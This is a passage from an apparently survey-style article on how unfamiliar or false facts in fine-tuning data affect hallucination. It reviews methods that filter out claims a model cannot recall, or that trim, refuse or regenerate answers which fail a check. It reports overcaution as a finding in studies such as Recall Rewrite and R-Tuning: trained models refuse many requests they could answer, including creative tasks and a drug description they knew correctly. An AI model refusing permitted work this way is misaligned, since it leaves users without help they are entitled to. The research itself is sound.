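This was a harsh test because half of the facts were unknown and training continued until the model had memorised nearly all of them. Instruction tuning usually takes only a few passes, so Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 Alpaca examples and five passes. A judge model picked out the examples that contained factual knowledge and turned them into short questions, and the test used 229 known ones. Accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% after three passes, then fell to 79.5% by the end. That drop of 7.4 points is about 17 questions, but the model finished only six questions below where it began. Accuracy ended at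 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

That loss is real but modest, and stopping after the third pass would have avoided it. The experiment also can't show how much of the loss came from false content and how much from unfamiliar content, because some of Alpaca's answers are false and there was no version of Alpaca restricted to known facts.

### Does the model start guessing, or does it forget?

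Schulman's explanation is behavioral, in that the model learns to answer whether or not it has stored the relevant facts. Kaplan and colleagues compare this explanation with two others. The model might have limited room for facts, so that new ones push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts that have similar internal representations, so that learning about one town damages what the model stored about another.

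In one experiment, a model was trained on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, answers and training were the same in both conditions, and the model learned every new fact in each. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points after training on a million places with name-like names, but by no more than 4 after training on a million with random identifiers.

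A limit on storage would predict similar losses in both cases, so that explanation looks wrong. In a further test with 10,000 places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced some of the pieces in each name with pieces of random identifiers:

| Name of the new place | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in held-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
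| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their account of the mechanism treats the model's knowledge as a memory that pairs a vector $k$ for each subject with a vector $u$ for its answer. For the subject Milan, the model scores every country and gives the one with the highest score. Now let it take a training step on a new subject $n$ with answer $a$. The score of any country $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by

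$$\delta_y(h) = \eta \, \langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_n,\; k_h \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The first product is how strongly the step pushes towards country $y$. The second is the overlap between the two subjects, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, then learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7 times as much as for Bergadena. One such push rarely matters. After thousands of them, some country may overtake Italy, and the model has then forgotten where Milan is.

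The formula predicts the order of the four conditions correctly but is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Random identifiers have a similarity of 0.45 to real cities, nearly two-thirds of the figure for name-like places, but they did about a fifth as much damage as those places. Kaplan and colleagues describe the account as qualitative.

The formula has no term for whether a fact is true, so it predicts that a correct fact about an unfamiliar town harms its neighbors as much as a false one. The experiments are consistent with this, since the kind of answer made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented names or random labels, a million name-like places still caused a drop of 38 to 41 points.

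Kaplan and colleagues consider these results hard to reconcile with a purely behavioral explanation, because the model saw the same number of unfamiliar facts in each condition. The results are strong evidence that interference happens, but weaker evidence against Schulman's account, for two reasons. First, a model could learn one habit of guessing for things that look like place names and another for things that look like serial numbers, in which case guessing would also spread among similar-looking facts. Second, the test set contained only facts that the model knew, so it couldn't detect an increase in invented answers to questions the model can't answer, which was Schulman's main worry.

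The *Flame* pilot fits Schulman's explanation better. Its model made more wrong claims after training on retrieval-aided biographies than after training on biographies it wrote itself, but just as many correct ones, so there was no sign of extra forgetting. Both effects may well be real, with guessing easier to see in long answers and forgetting easier to see after long training on isolated facts. If the problem is a guessing habit, the target answers need to change, while interference can be reduced by changing how the model trains. Leaving out unfamiliar claims should help in either case, and some filters now do that.

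In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the damage spreads. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study, and taught a model about 2,000 of them through further pre-training, leaving the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes.

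When every example of one attribute was about unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even though the test covered only people the model knew. Accuracy on the other attributes and on real-world questions also fell. The damage was mild when 20% of an attribute's examples were about unknown people and the rest were about known people, but severe when the researchers deleted the examples about known people. The overall proportion of unfamiliar facts in a dataset can therefore be misleading. A large dataset with one small topic that is entirely new to the model may do more harm than one with the same number of new facts scattered across familiar topics.

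Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention. After training on unknown people, the model gave less weight to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words, and accuracy fell along with the weight on the name. Consistent with this, the damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Performance fell by 16.6% on a task that used nearly the same words as the one with unknown facts but meant something different, compared with 6.7% on a task that had the same meaning in different words. This could be a particular problem for template-based data such as Hosen's study-abroad questions, where thousands of items share their phrasing.

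Similar wording alone can't be enough, though, because Kaplan and colleagues' random identifiers appeared in the same question as the real places and did little harm. The invented people all had ordinary-looking names, so in that experiment both the wording and the names overlapped. Dang and colleagues also found that adding known facts late, as little as 5% of the training data, repaired much of the damage.

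### Answers that are plainly wrong

Most filters target the first harm, but the evidence on it is weaker than one might expect. Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024) tested it directly in *Under the Surface*. They took 10,000 examples from each of three instruction datasets, two written by people (Dolly and Super-NaturalInstructions) and one generated (the cleaned version of Alpaca), and made half of the answers wrong. A program changed "True" to "False" and replaced numbers with random ones. For longer answers, GPT-4 changed the meaning so that the answer no longer fitted the instruction. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the original and corrupted versions and compared the results on 1,000 examples from FLAN 2021, another human-written dataset.

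The model trained on corrupted Super-NaturalInstructions did worse than the one trained on the original. In their written findings, Das and colleagues report a loss only for this dataset, which is surprising given that half of the answers were wrong. Part of the reason may be that they scored answers by their similarity to the reference answers, in wording or in overall meaning, and an answer with one wrong number is still similar to a correct one.

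The same problem affects their comparison of human and generated data. They conclude that both human-written datasets beat both generated ones, but on FLAN, the generated dataset cleaned Alpaca scored higher (0.121) than the human-written Super-NaturalInstructions (0.081). Their reading of 50 test answers by hand is more useful. In those answers, the models trained on generated data hallucinated significantly more. False answers, unfamiliar ones or both could explain the difference.

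A test at a single corruption rate of 50% is also weak evidence about ordinary datasets, since the audits of generated data described earlier mostly found factual errors in 5% to 30% of items. Natural errors also differ from planted ones. A generator tends to repeat a plausible mistake, so the trained model can learn a consistent falsehood, whereas planted random numbers follow no pattern and may partly cancel out.

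Some wrong data do little harm. Self-Instruct improved GPT-3 although only 54% of its items were fully valid. In the *Flame* pilot, Llama-2 7B got about 61% of its claims wrong when it wrote biographies from memory, yet fine-tuning it on 500 of these biographies lowered its FActScore by only 1.2 points. Training a model on its own mistakes presumably does little harm because it would have made them anyway. The same falsehoods could do more damage to a model that had the facts right.

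Mathematical and programming data with written-out reasoning may be another exception. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project that builds such datasets, verified the answers in its collection OpenThoughts-114K, then trained models on an unverified version to test whether verification had been worthwhile. The results suggested that verification may have hurt a model with 7 billion parameters and helped one with 32 billion. The project's third dataset uses no verification.

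Even if removing wrong solutions does not help in mathematics, that is poor grounds for leaving factual data unchecked. Removing them might not help because a solution with an error in its last line can still demonstrate twenty useful steps. Generators also fail most often on hard problems, so a filter that removes failures tends to leave the easy ones. Neither reason applies to a one-line answer about the capital of Tanzania, where a model can learn only the error from a wrong answer.

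*OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a project on reasoning about images and text, tried filtering its training examples by difficulty and by length. Both filters lowered the trained model's scores. The team attributed this to less varied answers and kept all 583,000 examples. A fact-checking filter that rejects many sound answers along with the false ones could reduce variety in the same way.

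## Filtering by what the trained model already knows

If unfamiliar claims do harm, developers need to test each claim on the model they are about to train and remove those it can't already recall. The results apply only to that model, so developers have to repeat the test for each new model.

A model can know a claim in this sense even if the claim is false. A filter for known claims would keep the false claim that the capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam if the model had learned it from old web pages. It would also remove the true claim that Kilimanjaro's highest cone is Kibo if the model had never learned it.

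### A classifier on the model's activations

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, the activations. Earlier research found that a simple classifier, known as a probe, can often predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, used a probe as a filter and compared it with a check against Wikipedia. For biographies, they worked as follows:

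1. They chose 7,207 people with Wikipedia pages. For each person they took the opening section of the page, and they also had the model write ten biographies from memory.
2. A language model split every text into atomic claims.
3. The external filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, the small document checker, found support for it on the person's Wikipedia page. The internal filter instead had the model read the claim, and applied the probe to the activations of the last token at a middle layer.
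4. To match lengths, they counted the surviving claims for each combination of text and filter, and cut every version down to the smallest count. They kept the claims with the highest scores, or the first ones in the case of unfiltered Wikipedia text.
5. Another model merged the remaining claims into a paragraph. If none remained, a refusal took the place of the answer.
6. They fine-tuned the model on each dataset and had it write biographies of 932 other people, which MiniCheck then scored against Wikipedia.

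The probe needs labelled examples, which MiniCheck supplied for another 250 people. The internal filter therefore still depends on documents, though far fewer of them.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B, which had already been instruction-tuned. The number of claims is the average per biography, excluding refusals.

| Training data | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
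| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia text, internal filter | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text, random filter | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, external filter | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, internal filter | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The internal filter produced the best model, even though the data it kept was less accurate than the external filter's. MiniCheck classified only 85.6% of the claims it kept as supported, whereas all the claims kept by the external filter were supported by definition. Filtering the Wikipedia text with the internal filter also brought a 12-point improvement, although nearly all of that text was presumably true already. This is what one would expect if training on true but unfamiliar claims harms the model.

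As a control, the random filter kept the same number of claims without regard to their accuracy. It still produced about half of the 47-point improvement, so much of the gain comes from writing less. Multiplying the columns gives roughly 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims per biography before training, and 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported claims after training with the internal filter. The model made far fewer errors, but it also lost more than half of its correct claims.

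The claims that remained were also vaguer. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the probe accepted claims such as "Von Raumer died" and "Raumer published books." Only MiniCheck accepted the claim that he became a professor at the University of Halle. The trained model picked up this vague style, and one of its biographies reads "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Such sentences are easy to support but almost useless. When two annotators rated the detail of 100 biographies, both gave the top score to only 37. Newman and colleagues argue that a vague answer can be better than a refusal because it provides some information.

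They repeated the experiment with two other models and with book plots and medical terms. The internal filter on the model's own text did best in every case, though by only 0.1 points for Llama-2 on plots. On TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, the external filter was slightly ahead (72.9% against 71.0% for Mistral), a difference well within the variation between runs. The internal filter's advantage may have disappeared because a one-fact answer leaves little room for vagueness. Training on TriviaQA's own correct answers did much worse than either filter and lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%.

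A probe can also fail completely. The one for Llama-2 rejected every claim in the Wikipedia biographies, which left nothing to train on.

### Token probabilities

A method that takes less compute uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of a claim. Low probabilities were a weak sign of false answers in the Alpaca experiment described earlier, but they are a more natural measure of how unfamiliar a claim is to the model.

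Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, split answers into atomic claims and scored the trained model's uncertainty about each using claim-conditioned probability. They marked the most uncertain quarter of the claims as unfamiliar. This threshold is arbitrary because it removes a quarter of the claims whether the model knows nearly all of them or hardly any.

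They tested the idea with Llama 3.1 8B on LFRQA, a collection of long human answers full of specialised facts. With ordinary fine-tuning, training on all of LFRQA instead of 10% of it lowered the share of supported claims in the model's biographies from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they removed the uncertain claims before training, accuracy rose as they added data. However, a judge model told to ignore truthfulness rated the resulting answers less helpful.

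Because of this loss, their main method, UNIT, leaves the answer intact and adds a closing section that lists the uncertain claims. The trained model is meant to write full answers and then warn readers which parts to doubt. The warnings were poor, with a balanced accuracy of 50.5% to 54.7% at picking out false claims, where guessing gives 50%. Even with the best possible threshold, the uncertainty score would have reached only about 62%.

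That ceiling is a serious problem for warning users about errors, but it matters less for filtering out unfamiliar claims, many of which are true. It means developers can't also use the score to check facts.

### Asking the model repeatedly

The most direct way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it several times, since guesses tend to vary. Kaplan and colleagues sorted short facts this way, but an answer in instruction data may contain dozens of claims or no single fact to ask about.

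*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the principle that this stage of training should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add knowledge. Meta's team took passages from the pre-training data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each. The model then answered each question several times without the passage, and a judge model compared the answers with the passage. When the answers were consistently wrong, the team trained the model to refuse the question. Comparing the answers with the passage is a stronger check than seeing whether they agree with each other, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

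**NOVA.** Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, built a filter for ordinary instruction data, which they call NOVA. The model that they plan to train answers each instruction $K$ times, and NOVA computes two scores. The first measures how much the answers differ:

$$F_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\Sigma + \frac{d}{2}\,(\log 2\pi + 1)$$

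Each answer is represented by the activations of its last token, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these lists. If the answers are close together in meaning, the determinant is small and so is the score. The second score compares the model's answers with the target answer in the dataset:

$$F_{\text{res}} = \frac{k_{\text{target}}}{K}$$

An entailment model groups answers that imply each other, and $k_{\text{target}}$ is the size of the group that matches the target. Suppose we ask a model ten times to name Kilimanjaro's highest cone, and six of its answers are Kibo, three are Mawenzi and one is Shira. $F_{\text{res}}$ is then 0.6 if the target answer is Kibo and 0.1 if it is Shira.

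NOVA divides the second score by the first to get a familiarity score. It then averages each example's familiarity rank with its quality rank from a reward model, and keeps the top-ranked examples. Si and colleagues applied this to a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4 and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the best 5%. MT-Bench, in the last column, tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training data | Supported claims in biographies | MT-Bench |
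|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 examples | 41.9% | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality alone | 43.7% | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by familiarity alone | 55.6% | 48.6 |
| Best 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5% | 64.6 |

Filtering by familiarity alone gave the most accurate biographies but made the model much worse at following instructions. Adding the quality score restored that ability but lowered accuracy by five points. The model answered every request for a biography and made slightly more claims than the one trained on all the data (33.8 against 32.0), so the improvement did not come from refusing or from making fewer claims.

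Some of the gain may come from using a small, selected dataset. Three published selection methods that don't account for familiarity scored between 46.7% and 47.2% with 5% of the data, more than halfway from the full dataset's score to NOVA's. With the original Alpaca answers, they scored about 48%, even closer to NOVA's 50.3%.

**Recall Rewrite.** NOVA keeps or rejects a whole example. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, question the model about each claim and remove only the claims that it can't recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has a commercial model write five questions about a claim. The model that they plan to train answers each question twice, from memory, and the commercial model decides whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Let $E$ be the number of questions with at least one supporting answer and $C$ the number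 with at least one contradicting answer. The claim counts as known if

$$E \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad C \le 2$$

Requiring support from two questions guards against a question that gives the answer away. The filter allows two contradictions because some questions are vague enough to have several correct answers.

One training example contains the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers supported the claim, so at least four questions had a supporting answer and the first condition held. Three questions each had an answer with the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków and Lublin), so $C$ was 3 and the claim failed. But nine of the ten answers gave 1596, and the year was the only new information in the claim, because the example's answer had already named Warsaw. A nearly identical claim about the move from Kraków to Warsaw passed because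 its questions happened to name Kraków as the previous capital.

Most verdicts are less awkward. One answer says that dark matter makes up 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the model's answers said 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. None of them supported the claim, and the answers to five questions contradicted it. The claim therefore clearly failed, and the rewritten answer leaves the figure out.

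Becker and colleagues applied the method to 3,467 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They generated about 400,000 answers with Qwen3 4B, the model to be trained, and spent $44 on the commercial model, or just over a cent per example. VeriScore costs far more, at $2.60 per answer, but the $44 excludes the cost of running Qwen. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. The rewriting model replaced 302 answers with refusals because it judged that too little was left.

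Some verdicts reflect the questions more than the model's knowledge. Almost a fifth of the rejected claims had no contradicting answer. In one of these cases, the claim was about large language models but the model's answers mentioned "language models", and the judge treated most of those answers as unrelated.

### The filters compared on the same data

Becker and colleagues also trained Qwen on the same prompts with other methods. FLAME replaces human answers to factual questions with the model's own. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers, but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support and has another model rewrite the rest. "UNIT, claims removed" is the version of Wu and colleagues' method that deletes uncertain claims. All the models wrote biographies of the same 500 people. The last column is calculated from the supported share and the number of supported claims.

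| Training data | Supported share | Supported claims | Refusals | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | about 9,800 |
| UNIT, claims removed | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | about 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims, but its model refused half of the requests and made half as many correct claims. The simpler UNIT filter prevented almost 3,000 unsupported claims with practically no loss of supported ones and no extra refusals. The better choice depends on how much harm a false claim does. A medical service might prefer Recall Rewrite, while someone looking for ideas to check later might prefer UNIT.

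Refusals account for much of the increase in Recall Rewrite's supported share. Recall Rewrite and the model trained on the original answers both wrote biographies of 248 of the people. For these people, the original-answer model averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims, a supported share of about 49%. Leaving out the other people therefore accounts for roughly 12 points of the 20-point increase, and better answers account for the remaining 8.

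A further experiment by Becker and colleagues supports this. They kept the Recall Rewrite filter but reduced the number of refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The trained model then refused 66 requests, and its supported share was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. The recall test may identify unknown claims more precisely than token probabilities do, but its large lead on biographies seems to depend on the refusals that come with it.

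On WildHalu, which asks about 500 subjects from fields such as computing and finance, the differences were smaller. Recall Rewrite raised the supported share from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals, and UNIT raised it to 81.2%, with no refusals. For a second model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised the supported share on biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, while refusals rose from 3 to 120.

FLAME did not help here, although the FLAME paper reported gains with a much larger model. Becker and colleagues point out that the method treats everything the model writes as known, including fabricated claims, so the training data may reinforce them. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but removes unsupported claims, and it did clearly better.

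### Changing only the share of known claims

The compared methods differ in more than how familiar their claims are to the model. Some start from different answers, and some use another model to rewrite them, so Becker and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals. They varied what share of the claims requiring knowledge the model already knew.

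| Known claims in training answers | Supported share in biographies | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The three models differed most in how often they refused. All three were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose other training answers contained nothing unfamiliar refused often. A plausible explanation is that its data followed a consistent rule of answering from what it could recall and refusing otherwise. The other two datasets broke this rule because they also trained the model to state facts it couldn't recall.

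This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but its effect was uneven. Going from 100% to 50% known claims lowered the supported share by 12 points, while going from 50% to 0% made almost no difference. The original dataset was about 79% known, so most real datasets probably lie between 50% and 100%, a range the test skips. The model trained on only unknown claims had a slightly higher supported share than the one trained on the original answers (39.1% against 36.0%). Its training answers were shorter, and a stronger model had rewritten them, so those changes may also reduce errors. Answer length also varied within the test, from an average of 16.5 claims in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown one, which should, if anything, have favored the unknown set.

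### False beliefs and excessive caution

A filter based on a model's knowledge can't correct the model's mistakes. In the dark matter example, the filter removed information in the original answer that could have corrected one.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that some of what a model has learned is false, and they treat being known and being supported by evidence as separate properties. Recall Rewrite has some protection because it only removes claims, so a falsehood gets through only if the original answer contains it and the model has also learned it. That should be fairly rare with careful human answers, but it is a greater risk with generated data, because the generator and the trained model may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages. Evidence Rewrite guards against this by checking the model's claims against Wikipedia. For generated data, the natural approach would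 be to keep only claims that pass both a fact-check and a recall test.

Newman and colleagues' best model learned from data in which about one claim in seven lacked support, which suggests that some false claims in the training data do little damage on average. But the experiments measured accuracy on new people and did not test whether the model had become more confident in the particular false claims it trained on.

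The other objection is that these filters teach the model caution rather than knowledge. Becker and colleagues largely agree. They describe Recall Rewrite's result as "a more conservative response policy" and say it shouldn't be read as better factual writing at the same level of coverage. They think retrieval or further pre-training is a better way to add knowledge, and that fine-tuning should avoid encouraging guesses.

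They also show that the caution is mostly justified. For 224 of the 248 people whom only the Recall Rewrite model refused to write about, the other model got fewer than 40% of its claims right. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the other model described as a Swedish singer. Only one of the 248, the Brazilian president Lula da Silva, had received a mostly correct biography.

In other cases, the model's caution was less appropriate. On WildHalu, it refused to describe Lovenox, a drug for blood clots, although the other model had made 21 claims about it, all correct. It also refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of these were creative tasks that need no facts, such as writing a joke about a tax official. This is partly because the rewriting model had replaced seven training answers with refusals even though the filter had removed nothing from them. Becker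 and colleagues suggest forbidding such refusals, which would be an easy improvement.

Caution doesn't make the model's remaining guesses more accurate. When the model did describe Glaceon, a Pokémon it evidently knew little about, it made 15 false claims, including that the creature has wings. The model trained on the original answers made only four.

### Teaching the facts first

Filtering removes the facts that a model doesn't know. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, instead teach the model those facts before fine-tuning and take them away afterwards. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can train and remove without changing the original model. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, the steps are:

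1. Train a knowledge adapter $\Delta_{\text{know}}$ on the facts that the instruction data contain, each in several wordings.
2. Freeze it and train a skill adapter $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$ on the instruction data, using the combined weights $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$.
3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$.

During the second step, the model already has every fact it needs, so training doesn't reward it for guessing. The skill adapter is meant to learn to write from stored knowledge, and to keep doing so when only the original model's knowledge is left.

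For long answers, Liu and colleagues trained entirely on invented people and subjects. They made several knowledge adapters with different facts about the same person. For one invented person, Avery Linwood, one adapter might contain only the birth year and another only the birthplace. The request for a biography stays the same, but the correct answer depends on which knowledge adapter is in use, so the skill adapter has to learn to use the facts stored in it.

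The method was compared with ordinary fine-tuning and several alternatives on Llama 3 8B. The "familiar subjects only" filter keeps training examples about well-known subjects or questions the model can already answer.

| Method | Biographies: correct claims | Claims per biography | Medical summaries: correct claims | Short questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.7% | 20.8 | 69.9% | 46.4% |
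| Familiar subjects only | 41.2% | 15.4 | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| FLAME | 30.3% | 18.2 | 67.9% | – |
| Fictitious data, no knowledge adapter | 15.4% | 20.6 | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 16.0 | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The familiarity filter helped with biographies but lowered accuracy on the other two tasks. Most of the evidence for such filters comes from biographies, so their benefits may not extend to every kind of instruction data. FLAME again did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. Prereq-Tune produced shorter biographies than ordinary fine-tuning, but multiplying the columns gives about 7 correct claims for both methods, with about 9 false claims for Prereq-Tune and 14 for ordinary fine-tuning.

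The knowledge adapter is essential, because training on the same fictitious data without it gave by far the worst biographies. Another test shows that the skill adapter draws on the facts stored in the knowledge adapter. Liu and colleagues made two knowledge adapters with conflicting facts about invented people, so that Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. The skill adapter had not been trained with either. The model's answers matched the facts in whichever knowledge adapter was in place 94.8% of the time for the first and 95.4% for the second.

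Removing the knowledge adapter also removed nearly all of the invented facts. The model then correctly answered only 4.0% of questions about its fictitious training data, about the same as a model that had never seen the data. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it answered 58.0% correctly. In principle, developers could limit the damage from false claims in generated data by letting the knowledge adapter absorb them and then discarding it. But a false claim about a real place could behave differently from a fact about an invented person, because it would conflict with what the original model already stores.

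## Discarding, trimming or repairing items that fail a check

An item that fails a check may still be mostly right. The sentence "Kilimanjaro, a dormant volcano in Kenya, rises 5,895 metres above sea level, and its highest cone is Kibo" makes three true claims and one false one, that the mountain is in Kenya. A pipeline can discard the sentence, delete the false claim and rewrite the rest, or substitute a refusal. It can also have the generator try again, either with the same prompt or with one changed after diagnosing the fault.

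| Option | Extra computation | Yield | Length of answers | Rare subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | None, except to generate replacements | Lowest | Long answers fail more often | Often lost |
| Delete claims and rewrite | A check of every claim and one rewrite | High | Shorter | Kept with little detail |
| Refuse | Almost none | Every item stays | Very short | Question kept, answer lost |
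| Try again | A new answer and new checks each time | Higher than discarding | Similar | Kept if an attempt passes, perhaps wrongly |
| Diagnose and regenerate | Several model calls, one after another | Higher still in the one direct comparison | Similar | As for trying again |

### Discarding

Discarding needs no further calls to a model, but a developer who wants a dataset of a fixed size has to generate replacements. If 40% of items pass, the developer must generate and check 2.5 items on average for each one kept. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) reduces this work by checking items while the generator is still writing them, and stopping at a contradiction, an arithmetic error or a formatting fault. Stopping early saves little computation when the fault comes late, and the biographies that Min and colleagues examined became less accurate towards the end.

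Replacing discarded items restores the size of the dataset but not its variety. Suppose half of the generated items are about well-known subjects and pass 80% of the time, while the other half are about obscure subjects and pass 20% of the time. Obscure subjects then make up a fifth of the filtered data, and generating more items from the same mixture leaves that share unchanged. To bring it back to half, the developer would have to generate four times as many items about obscure subjects as about well-known ones.

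### Deleting claims

Newman and colleagues' filters and Recall Rewrite both delete claims and merge the rest. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, did this at ten levels of strictness. Mistral 7B wrote a biography, GPT-4 split it into claims, and Mistral then judged each claim true or false. The probability it gave to "True" served as its confidence. With the claims $a_1, \dots, a_n$ in order from least to most confident, the pipeline deletes the first $j$ of them, where $j$ is the smallest number for which

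$$f(a_{j+1}, \dots, a_n) \ge c$$

Here $f$ is the share of the remaining claims that Wikipedia supports, and $c$ is the required level, from 0.1 to 1.0. GPT-4 merges the claims that are left into a paragraph.

Suppose Mistral's confidence in the Kilimanjaro claims is 0.4 for Kibo, 0.7 for Kenya, 0.9 for the dormant volcano and 0.95 for the height. Wikipedia supports three of the four, so the sentence passes unchanged at $c = 0.7$. At $c = 0.8$, the pipeline first deletes the Kibo claim, which is true, and the supported share falls to 0.67. It then deletes the false Kenya claim and stops. The check against Wikipedia could have identified the false claim directly, but deleting by confidence presumably makes it easier for the model to learn what to leave out when it can't consult Wikipedia.

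With 450 people and ten levels, the method could have produced 4,500 training examples, but it produced 3,302. An example is missing when no set of remaining claims reaches the required level. Apart from errors in splitting and merging, this happens only if the model's most confident claim is false, since a true one would satisfy every level on its own. So even the strictest deletion can't make some biographies accurate enough, probably those about obscure people.

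Gong and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on these examples and had it write biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how often they reached the requested level.

| Method | Level 0.8 | Level 0.9 | Level 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for accuracy | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, no training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Request in the prompt, after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

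The gain at 0.8 is about five biographies, which could easily be chance, but the gain at 1.0 is 43 biographies. Most biographies still missed the target. The trained model did better at 1.0 than at 0.9, perhaps because the strictest examples were so short that it only had to get a few claims right. With every method, the biographies contained less information as accuracy rose. At similar accuracy, the trained model included more facts than the untrained one, though Gong and colleagues say the gap is not large.

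Deleting a wrong claim works only when the other claims don't depend on it, and in a calculation every later line may. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) therefore deletes wrong statements from biographies, but cuts mathematical, medical and programming answers at the first wrong step and adds "Unsure from here". An evaluator model with access to a reference answer finds the errors. Under this method, the Alpaca item that adds five numbers to get 34 and then miscalculates their mean would keep its correct sum but lose its final answer.

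Llama 3 70B trained this way got 87% of its statements and steps right across the four fields, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of what a full answer needed, about half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning. The developers can control how cautious the model becomes by sampling five answers to each question from the model before training, then choosing whether to trim one of the better or worse ones. When they trimmed the two worst, the trained model could give almost no correct content.

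### Refusals

A refusal takes almost no effort to write, but it can teach a model to decline questions it could answer. Substituting a refusal can also remove a correct answer. For example, Becker and colleagues' filter replaced a correct identification of the Beatles song "Dear Prudence" with a refusal because the model they planned to train attributed the song's lyrics to U2 every time.

*KARL* (2026) compares several ways of training a model to decline when it doesn't know. R-Tuning, which builds refusals into the fine-tuning data, and two related methods made the model refuse more often but left it much less accurate than the base model. Ordinary fine-tuning gave high accuracy and no refusals. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that another method often kept its precision on new datasets but lost much of its recall, so it gave far fewer correct answers.

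A pipeline could mark a doubtful claim as uncertain or make it less specific, which would lose less information than deleting it. The reasoning in SYNTH includes markers of uncertainty, and *It's All Training* argues that a useful model should give the right century when it would otherwise give the wrong date.

### Writing another answer

Regenerating a failed answer keeps its subject in the dataset, but each retry gives the filter another chance to pass a false answer. Suppose the generator answers a question incorrectly every time, and the filter passes 10% of false answers. With five attempts, the probability that at least one false answer passes is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, if the filter's mistakes are independent. Retrying is meant to keep obscure subjects in the dataset, but it is riskiest on those subjects because the generator is more likely to get them wrong.

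Regeneration is safer when the repairing model has more information. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) includes a prompt for conversations whose last question has no proper answer. The prompt supplies only the conversation, so any missing facts have to come from the repairing model's memory. Its prompt for irrelevant material carries less risk because it specifies the text to remove and doesn't require new facts. *ZenGen* (2026) repeatedly repairs defective items and keeps the latest version of each. In any loop like this, the latest version should have to pass the original checks again.

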